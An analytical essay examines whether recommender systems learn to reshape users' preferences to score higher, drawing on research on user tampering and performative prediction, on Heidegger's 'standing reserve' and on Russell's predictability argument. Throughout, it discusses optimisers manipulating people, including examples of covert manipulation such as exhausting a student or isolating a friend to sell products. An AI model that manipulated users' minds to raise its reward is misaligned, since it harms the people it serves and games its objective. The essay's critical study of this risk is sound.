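# Optimisers that reshape human preferences to make them easier to satisfy

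## How a system can gain by changing what people want

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees, such as the next video on YouTube or the order of posts on Facebook. It usually chooses by predicting how that person will respond. A recommender is one kind of optimiser, a system or training process that selects whatever behaviour scores highest on a given measure. If the measure is people's response, the system can score well by finding items that suit their existing tastes or by shifting those tastes towards something easier to supply. Machine-learning researchers study the second possibility under names such as "preference manipulation" and "user tampering".

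The best-known version of this worry is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that algorithms make people more predictable. Long before such algorithms existed, the philosopher Martin Heidegger claimed that technology turns people into "standing reserve", a stock held ready for use. A few concepts from machine learning make both ideas easier to judge.

### What a recommender is scored on

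A platform company may care about advertising revenue, or about whether people will still enjoy its service next year. Neither goal helps much in deciding which post to show someone, because nobody can trace the effect of one such choice on revenue or loyalty. Platforms therefore rely on engagement, a score built only from users' moment-to-moment actions, as Arvind Narayanan explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. YouTube used click-through rate until 2012 and now ranks videos by expected watch time. Facebook uses a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments.

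Engagement is sometimes a poor proxy for what users want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who empties a bowl of chips. The host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, while she is hoping he will take it away. In the paper's model of a browsing session, an impulsive part of the user keeps going whenever an item appeals to it, and a reflective part decides the rest of the time. A longer session can mean that the user is getting more out of the platform, or that impulse controls more of the user's decisions. This problem arises even if the user's tastes never change, so it is separate from preference shift, though the two can easily occur together.

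Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps, where the reward is a number it receives after each action. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes a recommender in these terms. The state is the current user and her history on the platform, an action is a choice of items to show, and the reward is her feedback. A transition rule specifies how those items affect the state. Preference change enters through this rule, because the items shown now affect what the user wants later.

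How much the later effects of an action contribute to a system's score depends on the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps that count. A myopic system has a horizon of one step, so later effects add nothing to its score. Engineers often set the horizon through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) set γ to 0 for their myopic recommenders and to 0.99 for their long-horizon ones. At 0.99, a click 30 steps away counts for about 74 per cent of a click now. The researchers write that recommenders were traditionally myopic, but that optimising long-term engagement had become a growing trend, usually through reinforcement learning.

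### Three routes to a higher score

A satisfaction score can rise because the system serves existing preferences better, because it attracts users who are easier to serve, or because it changes its users' preferences. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) draw this distinction in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They consider a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can improve because it gets better at prediction, or because it changes its users in ways that make their clicks easier to predict. They call such a change auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in the data a learning system receives that its own outputs caused.

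The shift can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of a site's users click on 60 per cent of what they see and the other half click on 20 per cent, for an average of 40 per cent. If the site's choices drive away the second half, the average rises to 60 per cent, though the remaining users like nothing more than before. Total clicks fall unless new enthusiasts arrive, so whether the system gains by losing users depends on whether its score is an average or a total. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a news outlet whose inflammatory stories appeal to people with extreme views and alienate moderates. As an example of change in the same people, they cite evidence that seeing a fake news story makes it seem more accurate, which presumably raises later interest in such content.

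Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, put the same contrast into an equation. Let φ be the model now running and D(φ) the population's behaviour under it. Let θ be a new model, and D(θ) the behaviour that results once θ is running. The expected loss of θ after deployment is then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

A low value for the term outside the brackets means that the model suits people as they are, which is ordinary learning. A negative value for the bracket means that people's behaviour has changed in a way that lowers the model's loss, which the two researchers call steering. They acknowledge that the equation is a tautology, but it shows that a single score adds together two quantities which most people would judge very differently. Steering covers changes in who makes up the audience as well as changes in people's tastes.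 *Performative Power* (2022) notes that the distinction between learning and steering applies to objectives in general, so it holds for clicks or approval as much as for prediction error.

### Tastes, beliefs and clicks

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. It contrasts preferences, which concern how the world ought to be, with beliefs, which concern how it is. Someone who reads that her usual running shoes fall apart within a month and clicks on another brand has new information, but she still wants the same things from a shoe. If a year of fashion videos leads her to care about looks instead of comfort, her preference has changed.

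Technical work often uses "preference" more loosely. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, complain that "preferences" can cover beliefs and moods as well as likings, and Carroll and colleagues use the word for whatever drives a person's choices at a given moment. In that wide sense, new information alone, true or false, can shift a person's preferences. The fake-news case above is a change of belief. A reported shift can therefore mean only that people learned something, and helping them do that is a large part of what a recommender is for.

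Clicks alone cannot show whether a system has changed what people want. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) models people who learn what items are worth to them by trying them, so their clicks can change while their tastes stay the same. Ashton and Franklin note that when a system keeps retraining on its own users, it is hard to tell whether the system has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

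In a common model of choice, the probability that a person picks an item is proportional to e^(βv), where v is how much she values it and β is how consistently she acts on her values. Only the product βv affects what she picks. Doubling every v therefore has the same effect on her clicks as doubling β, so her clicks cannot show whether she has come to care more or has become less erratic. Franklin and colleagues cite a general proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that, without normative assumptions, observing behaviour cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rational she is. Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model from the start, and say some such assumption is almost necessary. Asking people directly helps a little, but they may answer dishonestly, and the wording of a question can sway them.

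### Easy to satisfy and easy to predict

Preferences are easier for an optimiser to satisfy when it can earn more reward under them. A person is more predictable when the optimiser can guess her next choice with less error. Writers on the subject often conflate ease of satisfaction with predictability.

If a user clicks on an item with probability p, a system scored on clicks gets an average score of p. A system scored on predicting whether she will click should guess the likelier outcome, and it errs with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Users who never click and users who click on everything are both perfectly predictable, but the click-scored system gets nothing from the first group, while the second is as easy to satisfy as users can be.

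Between these extremes, the two scores can favour different changes. If p moves from 0.4 to 0.7, clicks rise by 0.3 and errors fall from 0.4 to 0.3. If p moves down to 0.1, errors fall to 0.1 but clicks drop by three quarters. The system scored on accuracy therefore gains more by making her lose interest. On most real platforms, according to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, people engage with less than 1 per cent of recommended posts (on TikTok, a little over 5 per cent). On most of them, a program that always forecast "no response" would be right more than 99 per cent of the time but commercially worthless.

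Predictable users bring in more clicks when the system can use its predictions to pick, from thousands of items, the one a user will open. Carroll and colleagues built such a link between predictability and engagement into their simulation, in which users with certain preferences choose less randomly. These users engage more, so a system rewarded for engagement gains by shifting people toward those preferences.

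### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a user clicks on items she likes with probability 0.4 and on another kind, which she dislikes, with probability 0.1. Seeing four of the disliked items changes her taste, and from then on she clicks on the items she likes with probability 0.7.

Over h steps, serving her existing taste yields 0.4h clicks on average. Changing her taste first yields an average of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 clicks from the four items she dislikes, then 0.7 per step, for a total of 0.4 + 0.7(h − 4) when h is at least 4.

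| Horizon in steps | Clicks from serving the existing taste | Clicks from changing the taste first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 12 | 18.6 |

The system loses 1.2 clicks on the four disliked items. It gains back 0.3 at each later step, so it breaks even after four more, at h = 8. In general, if changing the taste takes k items, and the click rates are a for the old taste, b for the new one and c during the change, the break-even horizon is k(b − c)/(b − a). With a discount factor γ and no fixed end, the system gains clicks overall by changing her taste if γ^4 exceeds one half, or γ is above roughly 0.84.

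This works only if her preferences can be changed and stay changed. If her old taste came back fewer than four steps after the change, the system would never regain the clicks it gave up. People may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose, to protect their preferences from large changes. A user who ignored all four disliked items would keep her taste, and the system would lose 1.6 clicks. Recommender research long neglected the question of how strongly content influences people in practice, according to *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025).

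For the system to gain from the change, b must also exceed a. Carroll and colleagues suggest that some preferences might bring in more engagement than others because a platform has more content that suits them, or because they are stronger. Neither reason depends on whether the new preference is good for the person. A standard engagement score doesn't count the change itself as a benefit or a harm.

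Lastly, the system must optimise over a long enough horizon. A myopic system compares 0.4 with 0.1 at the first step and shows the item she likes. It has no incentive to change her taste, but it may do so anyway, since the items she likes may also alter her taste. Carroll and colleagues warn that myopic recommenders can influence users in systematically undesirable ways.

An incentive can exist without any system finding it. Dividing all the click rates in the example by 50 brings them closer to real ones and leaves the break-even horizon at eight steps, because the formula depends only on ratios. But the benefit of changing her taste becomes much harder to detect, because telling a click rate of 0.014 from one of 0.008 takes about 120 times as many observations as telling 0.7 from 0.4. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) lists weak signals, long horizons and the hidden state of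 the user among the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning in recommenders. The same obstacles make it harder for a system to learn to manipulate users.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

People's preferences change even without a recommender, so a claim that a system shifted them needs a comparison. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural. It measures a system's influence as the distance between the path preferences take under the system's policy and the path they would take under a baseline policy, though nobody can observe both paths in the same person.

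Formal models avoid the problem by assuming both. They show what follows from stated assumptions. In the click example, the break-even point at eight steps follows with certainty from the numbers given. A model can show that an incentive exists and which conditions would remove it, but not whether people resemble the model.

In a simulation, researchers can test whether a learning algorithm discovers that it can gain by changing users' preferences, since an incentive to do so does not guarantee that it will. They can also read off the simulated users' true preferences, but they must supply the rule by which those preferences change. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), researchers usually take this rule from existing models of opinion and psychology or fit it to data. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built their recommendation environment so that shifts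 happen, and Carroll and colleagues likewise chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive. Such results show what an algorithm does when manipulation is available and profitable, but give little evidence of how often it is.

Training experiments use a working model, such as a language model, instead of a toy learner, and reward it for users' approval. They can show that a particular reward is enough to produce manipulative behaviour in the type of system that companies deploy, and a second run with a different reward can show that the reward caused the behaviour. If the users are simulated, the experiment cannot show that real people's preferences would change.

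Finding out whether recommenders change what people want requires studying people. Logs of past use are weak evidence, because users who saw different content often differed beforehand. Randomly assigning people to different recommenders provides a baseline, at least for group averages. Researchers must still infer preferences from clicks or survey answers, which are ambiguous. A shift in users' preferences also doesn't show whether training rewarded the system for causing it, because a myopic recommender that altered tastes by accident could produce the same experimental result as one that had learned to alter them.

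## Heidegger's claim that technology turns people into standing reserve

Heidegger's idea of standing reserve comes from a philosophical argument about dams, aircraft and forestry, which does not cover learning systems or scores. He first presented it in four lectures to the Club of Bremen on 1 December 1949, according to Babich's *Constellating Technology*. Philosophy Now's *Heidegger and Faulkner Against Modern Technology* reports that he reworked the material for a Munich lecture in November 1953 and published it the following year. Heidegger had been a member of the Nazi party and never publicly renounced his membership, as Sanderson notes in *Martin Heidegger on Technology*. He returned to university teaching only in 1951.

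### Technology as a way of revealing

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepts the common definition of technology as a means to an end and a human activity, and says it fits a hydroelectric plant as well as a sawmill. He objects that the definition, though correct, encourages people to think that everything depends on handling technology properly, as they would any tool, so they never ask what technology is.

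To examine the definition, Heidegger asks what a means is. A means brings about an effect, so he turns to causes, using a silver chalice as his example. Philosophers have traditionally given it four causes: the silver, the shape, the religious rite it is for, and the silversmith. A modern reader tends to count only the silversmith. In Heidegger's reading of the Greeks, all four are jointly responsible for the chalice, and together they let it appear as what it is. He calls this "bringing-forth", a term that also covers a blossom opening by itself. Bringing-forth is one kind of "revealing", his word for how things come to show up as anything at all.

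Much of Heidegger's argument depends on his claim that technology is a way of revealing. He means that machines and methods depend on things already appearing to people in a certain way. Sanderson gives the example of a forest, which a person may see as sacred or simply as a supply of wood. For Heidegger, this difference comes before any decision about what to do with the trees.

Heidegger reaches this conclusion largely through the history of Greek words, and a reader may well doubt that etymology can support it. But his description of modern technology does not depend on the etymology. Someone who rejects his account of Aristotle can still ask whether things now appear to us mainly as supplies.

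### From the Rhine to the runway

According to Heidegger, modern technology reveals things by "challenging-forth" (*Herausfordern*), which means treating nature as something that must supply energy for people to extract and store. The old windmill did not do this, because its sails turn only when the wind blows and it stores no energy. In a coal district, by contrast, people treat the ground itself as a deposit, and miners stockpile the coal so that its heat is available when someone wants it.

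In *Positionality*, one of the four Bremen lectures in *Bremen and Freiburg Lectures*, Heidegger follows the coal further. Its heat makes steam, which drives turbines that power a factory. The factory's machines make tools, and workers use the tools to set up and maintain more machines. Heidegger argues that the chain has no endpoint. Each link exists to supply the next, and the whole chain runs in a circuit.

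Heidegger's best-known example is a power station on the Rhine. The river's pressure turns the turbines, which produce current for a long-distance network. He thinks the station relates to the river differently from the old wooden bridge that had joined its banks for hundreds of years. The river now belongs to the station, as its supplier of water power. He also contrasts this Rhine with the one in a hymn by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin.

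He then considers an obvious objection, that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape. Perhaps, he replies, but only as something on call for a tour group that the vacation industry has sent there. His claim therefore isn't about physical damage, since sightseers don't damage the river. The claim is also hard to refute, because if a critic points to people who enjoy the river for its beauty, Heidegger can describe their enjoyment as another use. Sanderson argues similarly that someone who wants to save the trees in a state park for hikers is still treating them as a resource.

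"Standing reserve" (*Bestand*) is Heidegger's name for what things become when people reveal them in this way. The German word ordinarily means a stock or store. In a translator's note to Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*, William Lovitt explains that the emphasis is on whether people can order up and replace a thing, not on whether it lasts. Heidegger grants that an airliner on a runway is surely an object, but as part of a transport system it is there only to make transport possible, with every component ready for take-off, and another aircraft in the same condition would do just as well.

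Sanderson points out that people have arguably always collected and stored resources. For Heidegger, the change is that nearly everything now appears as a resource. Plunkett (2024) also puts the treatment of things as resources at the centre of Heidegger's later work.

Heidegger's last main term is "enframing", Lovitt's translation of *Gestell*. In everyday German the word means a rack or a frame, but Heidegger uses it for the demand on people to reveal everything as standing reserve. Andrew Mitchell, who translated the Bremen lectures, prefers "positionality", and Babich suggests "the set-up".

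Heidegger thinks that enframing began to take hold before modern machines existed, and no machine is an instance of it. Seventeenth-century physics treated nature as a system of forces that people could calculate in advance, more than a century before powered machinery. This claim is the closest he comes in the essay to the idea of making something more predictable, and it is about nature, not people.

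### The forester and the newspaper

Heidegger asks who does this ordering. He answers that people do, but only because they are themselves under a demand to exploit nature's energies. He then asks whether people don't belong in the standing reserve even more originally than nature does, citing as evidence the talk in his day of "human resources" and the "supply of patients" for a clinic.

Heidegger gives a longer example of a forester who measures the trees that have come down, and whose daily round looks no different from his grandfather's. Profit-making in the lumber industry now governs his work, whether he knows it or not. The industry sells the wood for its cellulose, the fibre used to make the paper that newspapers and illustrated magazines need. These publications in turn get the public to swallow what they print, so that, in Lovitt's translation, "a set configuration of opinion becomes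 available on demand."

The forester in this chain supplies labour, and his attitudes don't matter; he may love the forest as much as his grandfather did. Heidegger comes closer to saying that technology changes minds when he discusses the newspaper reader. The public ends up with certain opinions, which are available for use like coal in a stockpile. Heidegger doesn't say who uses them or for what purpose. Election campaigns and advertising would both fit, but these are guesses.

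Heidegger may have added the remark about opinion on demand later. In the 1949 wording that Babich quotes, the chain ends with the public devouring the newspapers. She places the passage in postwar Germany, where planning and journalism needed enormous amounts of paper, and suggests that the woodsman was really working for the pamphlet industry. Public opinion also mattered a great deal then, because Germans had yet to settle what kind of government would rebuild the country.

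Heidegger does not say whether "opinion" here means beliefs or preferences, or how it gets its set configuration. Newspapers might change what readers want, give many of them the same information, or print what most of them already thought. Any of these would give a politician a body of opinion to draw on, but only the first would shift preferences.

### The radio listener

The Bremen lectures go further than the essay on this point. In the passages Babich translates, radio and film belong to the standing reserve through which the modern public comes into being. Every listener who turns the dial is "a piece of the standing reserve", even if he believes he is entirely free to switch the set on or off.

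Heidegger's reason is that the broadcasting industry needs an audience it can reach, and the listener is part of that audience whichever station he picks. It is not that the programmes have changed the listener's views. Babich connects the remark with the Canadian media theorist Dallas Smythe, who explained why access to a broadcast audience is valuable to manufacturers. If the comparison is right, the listener's tastes hardly matter as long as he is in the audience.

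Heidegger also imagines every radio on earth suddenly disappearing. He expects that people would be bored, empty and at a loss, and that their daily routines would break down. Here he does seem to say that a device has changed what people need, since earlier generations managed without it. But the need is for radio in general, not for a particular kind of programme, and he offers no evidence about how listeners would really behave.

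Other examples in the lectures have nothing to do with media. Heidegger says that men and women must report for a work service because the authorities have conscripted them. Conscripts are on call in his sense even if they hate it. In one of the later *Four Seminars*, he says that objects have given way to consumer goods at the disposal of consumers, who themselves have a place in the market. Neither example requires people to have changed their minds about anything.

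### Who is in control

Heidegger rejects the idea that someone like a press baron or a propaganda ministry is behind what happens in the newspaper example. In the lecture *Positionality*, he says that ordering the world in this way is bound to look like a human scheme of exploitation, but that this appearance is an illusion. The purpose of the ordering is to have more things available to order, not to make a profit.

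This is hard to reconcile with Heidegger's example of the forester, in which profit-making is supposed to govern the forester's work. Perhaps Heidegger means that profit explains why the lumber company wants this wood today, but not why a forest appears as a quantity of cellulose in the first place. Neither text contains a direct answer to the objection that companies see forests as cellulose because there is money in it.

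Heidegger (1962) makes a stronger claim about control in *The Turning*, where he writes that technology seems to be a means in human hands, but in truth people have to assist it. But in the essay he says that enframing happens neither outside all human activity nor "decisively through man", and he denies that it is a fate that compels anyone. Sanderson takes this to mean that people share responsibility for keeping enframing going, because they use the technology, although no person or group started it.

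On Heidegger's account, people may also be unaware that they have become standing reserve. The forester need not know what governs his work, and in a seminar held after the protests of May 1968, Heidegger says that modern man stands in a new relation to being and knows nothing of it. An opinion survey would therefore be poor evidence for or against his claim. If respondents said they did not feel like a resource, he could reply that he had never expected them to.

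### Whether people can become standing reserve

Heidegger seems to contradict himself on whether people end up as standing reserve. Just after the forester example, on page 18 of Lovitt's translation, he writes that man "never is transformed into mere standing-reserve". Nine pages later he warns that man is on the brink of a fall, where he "will have to be taken as standing-reserve".

Heidegger argues that people never become mere standing reserve because they take part in the ordering. An airliner only stands ready for use, whereas a forester stands ready for the lumber industry but is also one of the people who treat the trees as timber.

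Heidegger's later warning describes a world in which things matter to people no longer even as objects but only as stock, and people do nothing but order that stock about. At that point, he says, people will have to be taken as stock themselves. He doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that people who can see everything only as stock have no other way to see themselves. They would also struggle to notice this, because they believe themselves lords of the earth.

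The two statements are compatible if one is about what people are and the other is about how they appear. People would then always be more than stock, since they do the ordering, but a time could come when nobody saw them as anything more. This fits Heidegger's description of the danger. He says the main threat comes from enframing rather than from lethal machines, because enframing may shut people off from every other way of revealing, including any other way of understanding themselves.

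Sanderson, by contrast, says that humans do become standing reserve within enframing, and cites the remark about human resources. The lines he quotes in support end before the sentence containing "never". He sees the limit in enframing itself, a worldview that he says dominates modern life more than other worldviews dominated earlier periods, but never completely determines what people think and do. In his view, people can still learn to put a device down as freely as they pick it up.

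Babich sees less room for escape, because in her account nobody can opt out of the technological system or accept only half of it. She works mainly from Heidegger's 1949 lectures, in which the radio listener is already a piece of the reserve. Heidegger later recommended a kind of mindfulness towards technology, which he called *Gelassenheit*, but she thinks it is harder to achieve than it sounds.

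Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of text. The essay is more guarded than the lectures, but its reason for saying "never" also applies to the radio listener, since he still turns the dial. Elsewhere in the essay, Heidegger places a man at a switchboard and an engineer in a drafting room within enframing, along with the machines, as "stockpart, available resource, or executer" (someone who carries things out). The reading best supported by both texts is therefore that people are part of the standing reserve and also help to run it. The bare statement that technology turns people into standing reserve omits this second role.

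### What the claim asserts and what it leaves unsaid

Stated as exactly as the texts allow, Heidegger's claim has four parts:

1. In the modern age, things show up mainly as stock, on call for further use and replaceable by equivalents.
2. People show up in this way too, for instance as a workforce, a supply of patients, an audience or a public with opinions on hand.
3. People also do the ordering, so they are never only stock, but they risk being taken for nothing else, even by themselves.
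4. No individual or group controls this way of revealing, and it is not an unalterable fate.

Heidegger also claims that newspapers and magazines give public opinion a set form. A social scientist could investigate this, but Heidegger does not support it with a comparison, for example between districts with and without newspapers. He writes in the present tense about media that already existed, so he may not have been predicting anything.

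Heidegger does not explain how a device alters a preference. He says that the press gets the public to swallow what it prints, but not how. He does not describe newspapers trying to raise some measure of success by changing their readers, or editors learning from readers' responses what to print next. He also does not say what people wanted before they read the papers, or whether their new opinions are easier to satisfy. He does not conclude that readers whose opinions are "available on demand" have become more predictable. A stock of opinion is only useful to someone who knows what is in it, but a politician could find that out by asking.

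People can also be standing reserve without any change in their preferences, as the conscript is. Not every change in preferences makes someone standing reserve, either. A woman who comes to love opera because a friend keeps taking her has new tastes, but she is not on call for anything.

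## Russell's argument that algorithms make people more predictable

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and lead author of a widely used AI textbook, supplies the mechanism missing from Heidegger's account. An algorithm receives a score that rises if its users change in a certain way, so it learns to change them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he treats this as an early case of a general danger. Engineers build machines to pursue a fixed objective, and if the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more damage by achieving it. He calls the harm from social media "just a foretaste", since its algorithms are fairly unintelligent.

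### The passage and its premises

In about a paragraph, Russell argues that content-selection algorithms change what people want. Companies typically design these algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items she sees. Russell says that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show her what she likes. The algorithm can then feed her items that she will probably click on, which brings in more revenue. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this respect. Like any rational entity, he writes, the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to maximise its reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences, though he acknowledges that some humans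 helped.

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. The algorithm maximises clicks. (Empirical: it depends on what companies have built.)
2. More predictable users yield more clicks. (Partly conceptual, partly empirical.)
3. Content can change what users prefer. (Empirical.)
4. People with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on. (Empirical.)
5. Therefore the algorithm learns to move people towards extreme views.

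A user who never clicks is also predictable, so finding out whether people who become more predictable also click more requires evidence from real users.

Few people would deny that content can change preferences somewhat, but Russell's argument requires the changes to be large and lasting enough to make up for any clicks the algorithm loses by causing them.

The argument's political importance depends mostly on the claim that people with extreme views are more predictable. Russell supports this claim only with an aside, saying that die-hard centrists may have their own category of irresistible articles but that it isn't easy to imagine what it would contain. But politics is only a small part of what people click on. In a later interview, Russell describes an algorithm learning that a user would rather have the cricket scores than Kim Kardashian. A fan who opens every match report may be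 as predictable as any partisan. In that case, an algorithm would favour extreme views only if they were more profitable than an obsession with cricket, or easier to bring about.

The conclusion also depends on two premises that the passage doesn't state. First, the algorithm's score must count later clicks, because if it counts only immediate ones, the score doesn't improve when a user will click more next month. Second, training must find the strategy of changing users, even though any one item has a small and noisy effect on a user's later behaviour.

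### Russell's later statements

Russell repeated the argument, slightly changed, in his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures. The New Statesman quotes him as speaking of users with "more extreme preferences", which need not be political.

He was more cautious on a World Economic Forum podcast around the same time. Asked how AI drives polarisation, he replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because social media companies keep the relevant data to themselves. Researchers had analysed some data sets, but he called the results suggestive, not conclusive. He then said that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". This is a good deal weaker than the book, where he states as fact that the algorithms on existing platforms learn to modify the user's mind. Such a model may also be built on the assumption it is used to support. Carroll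 and colleagues, for example, assumed in their simulation that users with particular preferences choose less randomly, so the simulation can't be evidence that people with extreme views choose less randomly.

In other ways the podcast version is stronger. Russell says that the algorithm learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next item from a user's history of perhaps a thousand clicks and non-clicks, and that this policy maximises the long-term rate of clicking. This supplies the missing premise about later clicks, but it is a claim about how platforms build their systems, and he cites no platform as an example. He also says that the algorithm makes people "more susceptible to clicking" on whatever it sends them. This describes people who are easier to satisfy, and it avoids the problem that a predictable user might never click. But he later repeats that the algorithm cares about predictability.

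Russell's algorithm doesn't need to understand psychology. He says it contains no concept of human beings and represents each person only as a click history. No single item needs to have much effect either, since a user may receive hundreds of small nudges a day. He also gives people a larger role than he does in the book. He argues that a clickbait and disinformation industry has hijacked the algorithms' ability to change users and produced the polarisation that suits its purposes. If so, even a clear rise in polarisation would not show how much of it the algorithms had caused by themselves.

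Russell has since put the argument in more mathematical terms, in an interview with the Foresight Institute. According to getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI*, a summary of the interview, he says that steadily feeding people slightly more extreme content moves them, over weeks and months, to positions where they are highly predictable. The summary presents this as a mathematical result that hard optimisation of an incomplete objective pushes the variables it ignores to extreme values. But an extreme value here means either end of a variable's range. If a click-maximising system ignores how much its users care about politics, the mathematical result is as compatible with total indifference as with fanaticism. Whether indifference or fanaticism brings in more clicks is again an empirical question.

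Changing preferences also complicate Russell's own proposal to build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. He told Quanta Magazine that such machines could learn people's "meta-preferences", or preferences about which ways of changing preferences are acceptable.

### A forerunner from 2017

Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter argued in *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017), two years before Russell's book, that a social network's "curator algorithm" could learn to manipulate its users. They describe the algorithm as a reinforcement learner that acts partly on an estimate of the user's state of mind. Its reward is the network's profit, or a proxy such as the time the user spends on the site each day.

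The paper sorts manipulation into three orders, using the example of a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. He can ask customers to buy another, which is direct and transparent (first order). He can put up advertisements of people enjoying their drinks, which is indirect, but customers can still see what he is after (second order). Or he can hand out very salty free snacks, so that customers get thirsty without knowing why (third order).

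A curator algorithm that sells energy drinks might similarly wait until a student is awake late before an exam and then show her an advertisement. With a third-order strategy, it would first choose content that exhausts her, and might disrupt her sleep over a longer period. An algorithm that sells dating-site memberships might encourage a group of friends to talk without one of their members, so that the excluded friend feels lonely and responds better to the advertisements.

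These examples have the same structure as Russell's argument, because the algorithm makes the user easier to sell to without losing anything that counts towards its objective. But they don't involve extreme views or predictability. The student's tastes may not have changed, since all she needs is a good night's sleep, and her tiredness is a preference shift only in the broad technical sense.

Albanie and colleagues ran no experiment and argue by analogy. They write about what the next generation of algorithms may do, whereas Russell writes about what has already happened. One of their main examples is a reinforcement learner that learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner. But a game program can play repeatedly and soon gets the result, while the effect of disrupted sleep on sales might take weeks to appear. Their other main example comes from the 2016 US election,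 when companies found by trial and error that targeted fake political stories were very good at attracting clicks. This shows that trial and error can lead to harmful content that makes money immediately, but not that the content made money by changing its readers.

They also cite an earlier news recommender as evidence that reinforcement learning suits the task. That system was a contextual bandit, which tries out items and learns which ones get the best immediate response from which users. Such a bandit has no incentive to tire users out, because it gets no credit for what they do later.

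As a short-term remedy, the paper proposes a partial firewall that would keep some information about users' responses from the algorithm, because an algorithm can't learn to use a strategy without observing its effect. The paper acknowledges the drawback that the network uses the same feedback to improve its service.

### Extreme content as a by-product

Zach Freitas-Groff asked for evidence of Russell's claim in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (zdgroff 2021, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*). He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users' preferences, but doubted that current systems were already doing this, because he thought it was hard to make people more predictable. He suggested that any gain from doing so would be hard to distinguish from noise, and small compared with the gain from showing people what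 they already wanted to click on.

He also pointed out that an algorithm can make people more predictable without changing what they want. A user who discovers a new YouTube channel may well click on its later videos, so an algorithm has an incentive to introduce her to it. She has learned about the channel, but her tastes may not have changed. Ozzie Gooen replied that the line between information and preferences is thin, and asked whether a disagreement about abortion would be one of information or of preferences.

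A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation of the pattern that worried Russell. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. Seeing it makes them more extreme, they click on more of it, and the cycle reinforces itself. The change in users is real on this account, but it is a by-product, and the algorithm would have shown them the same content if their views had stayed fixed. (Russell also called polarisation a by-product on the podcast, but he meant only that the companies had not intended it.)

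Many well-known anecdotes fit both explanations. According to Quanta Magazine, one researcher said that after she watched Donald Trump's campaign rallies on YouTube, the site recommended white supremacist rants. She said videos about vegetarianism also led to videos about veganism, and jogging videos led to ultramarathon videos. A system with a long-term plan might make these recommendations to create devoted viewers. But a system that predicts only the next click would make them too if, for example, people who watch jogging videos also tend to click on ultramarathon videos.

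Freitas-Groff also argued that changing someone's outlook probably takes many videos, and the algorithm receives a reward for each one the person watches. He expected these direct rewards to be far larger than any later gain from the person's changed behaviour. If he is right, the later gain has little influence on what the algorithm learns, even when it counts towards the algorithm's score.

Ordinary feedback can also make users more predictable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, start from Russell's sentence about modifying the user's mind and describe two effects. Recommenders show popular items to more people, which makes those items even more popular, and people come to like the kinds of content they see often. Together, these effects make users more alike and therefore more predictable. Ashton and Franklin say such changes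 are often unintended, though they suit the system's owners. The predictable user they describe has average tastes and is nearly the opposite of Russell's extremist.

### A test that separates the explanations

Freitas-Groff proposed an experiment in which one group would use a recommender and another would not. Both groups would then enter the same environment, and researchers would check whether the recommender's users had become more predictable. This would test whether recommenders change people. As reallyeli objected, it would not show why the algorithm had chosen the content that changed them, since we would also expect a change if the by-product explanation were correct.

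Instead, reallyeli suggested giving the algorithm a choice between two items. People are very likely to click on the first and less likely to click on the second, but the second makes those who click on it more polarised. If extreme content spreads only because it gets clicks now, the algorithm should choose the first item.

For the test to work, polarised users must also click more later, as Russell believes they do. Suppose people click on item A 10 per cent of the time, with no lasting effect. They click on item B only 6 per cent of the time, but anyone who does will click on 12 of the next hundred items instead of 10. Showing item A then adds 0.10 clicks on average. Showing item B adds 0.06 immediately and 0.06 × 2 = 0.12 later, or 0.18 in total. A system that counts only the next click will therefore choose A, but one that also counts clicks on the next hundred items will choose B.

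A control is also necessary, because an algorithm might choose B for some unrelated reason. Later in the thread, reallyeli asked whether training would still produce an algorithm that recommends extreme content if that content did not make people's views more predictable. In the example, the control is a version in which B still polarises people but leaves their later click rate at 10 per cent, so B is worth only 0.06. If the algorithm then switches back to A, it was choosing B for the later clicks. For real platforms, reallyeli guessed that training would select the same algorithm either way, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

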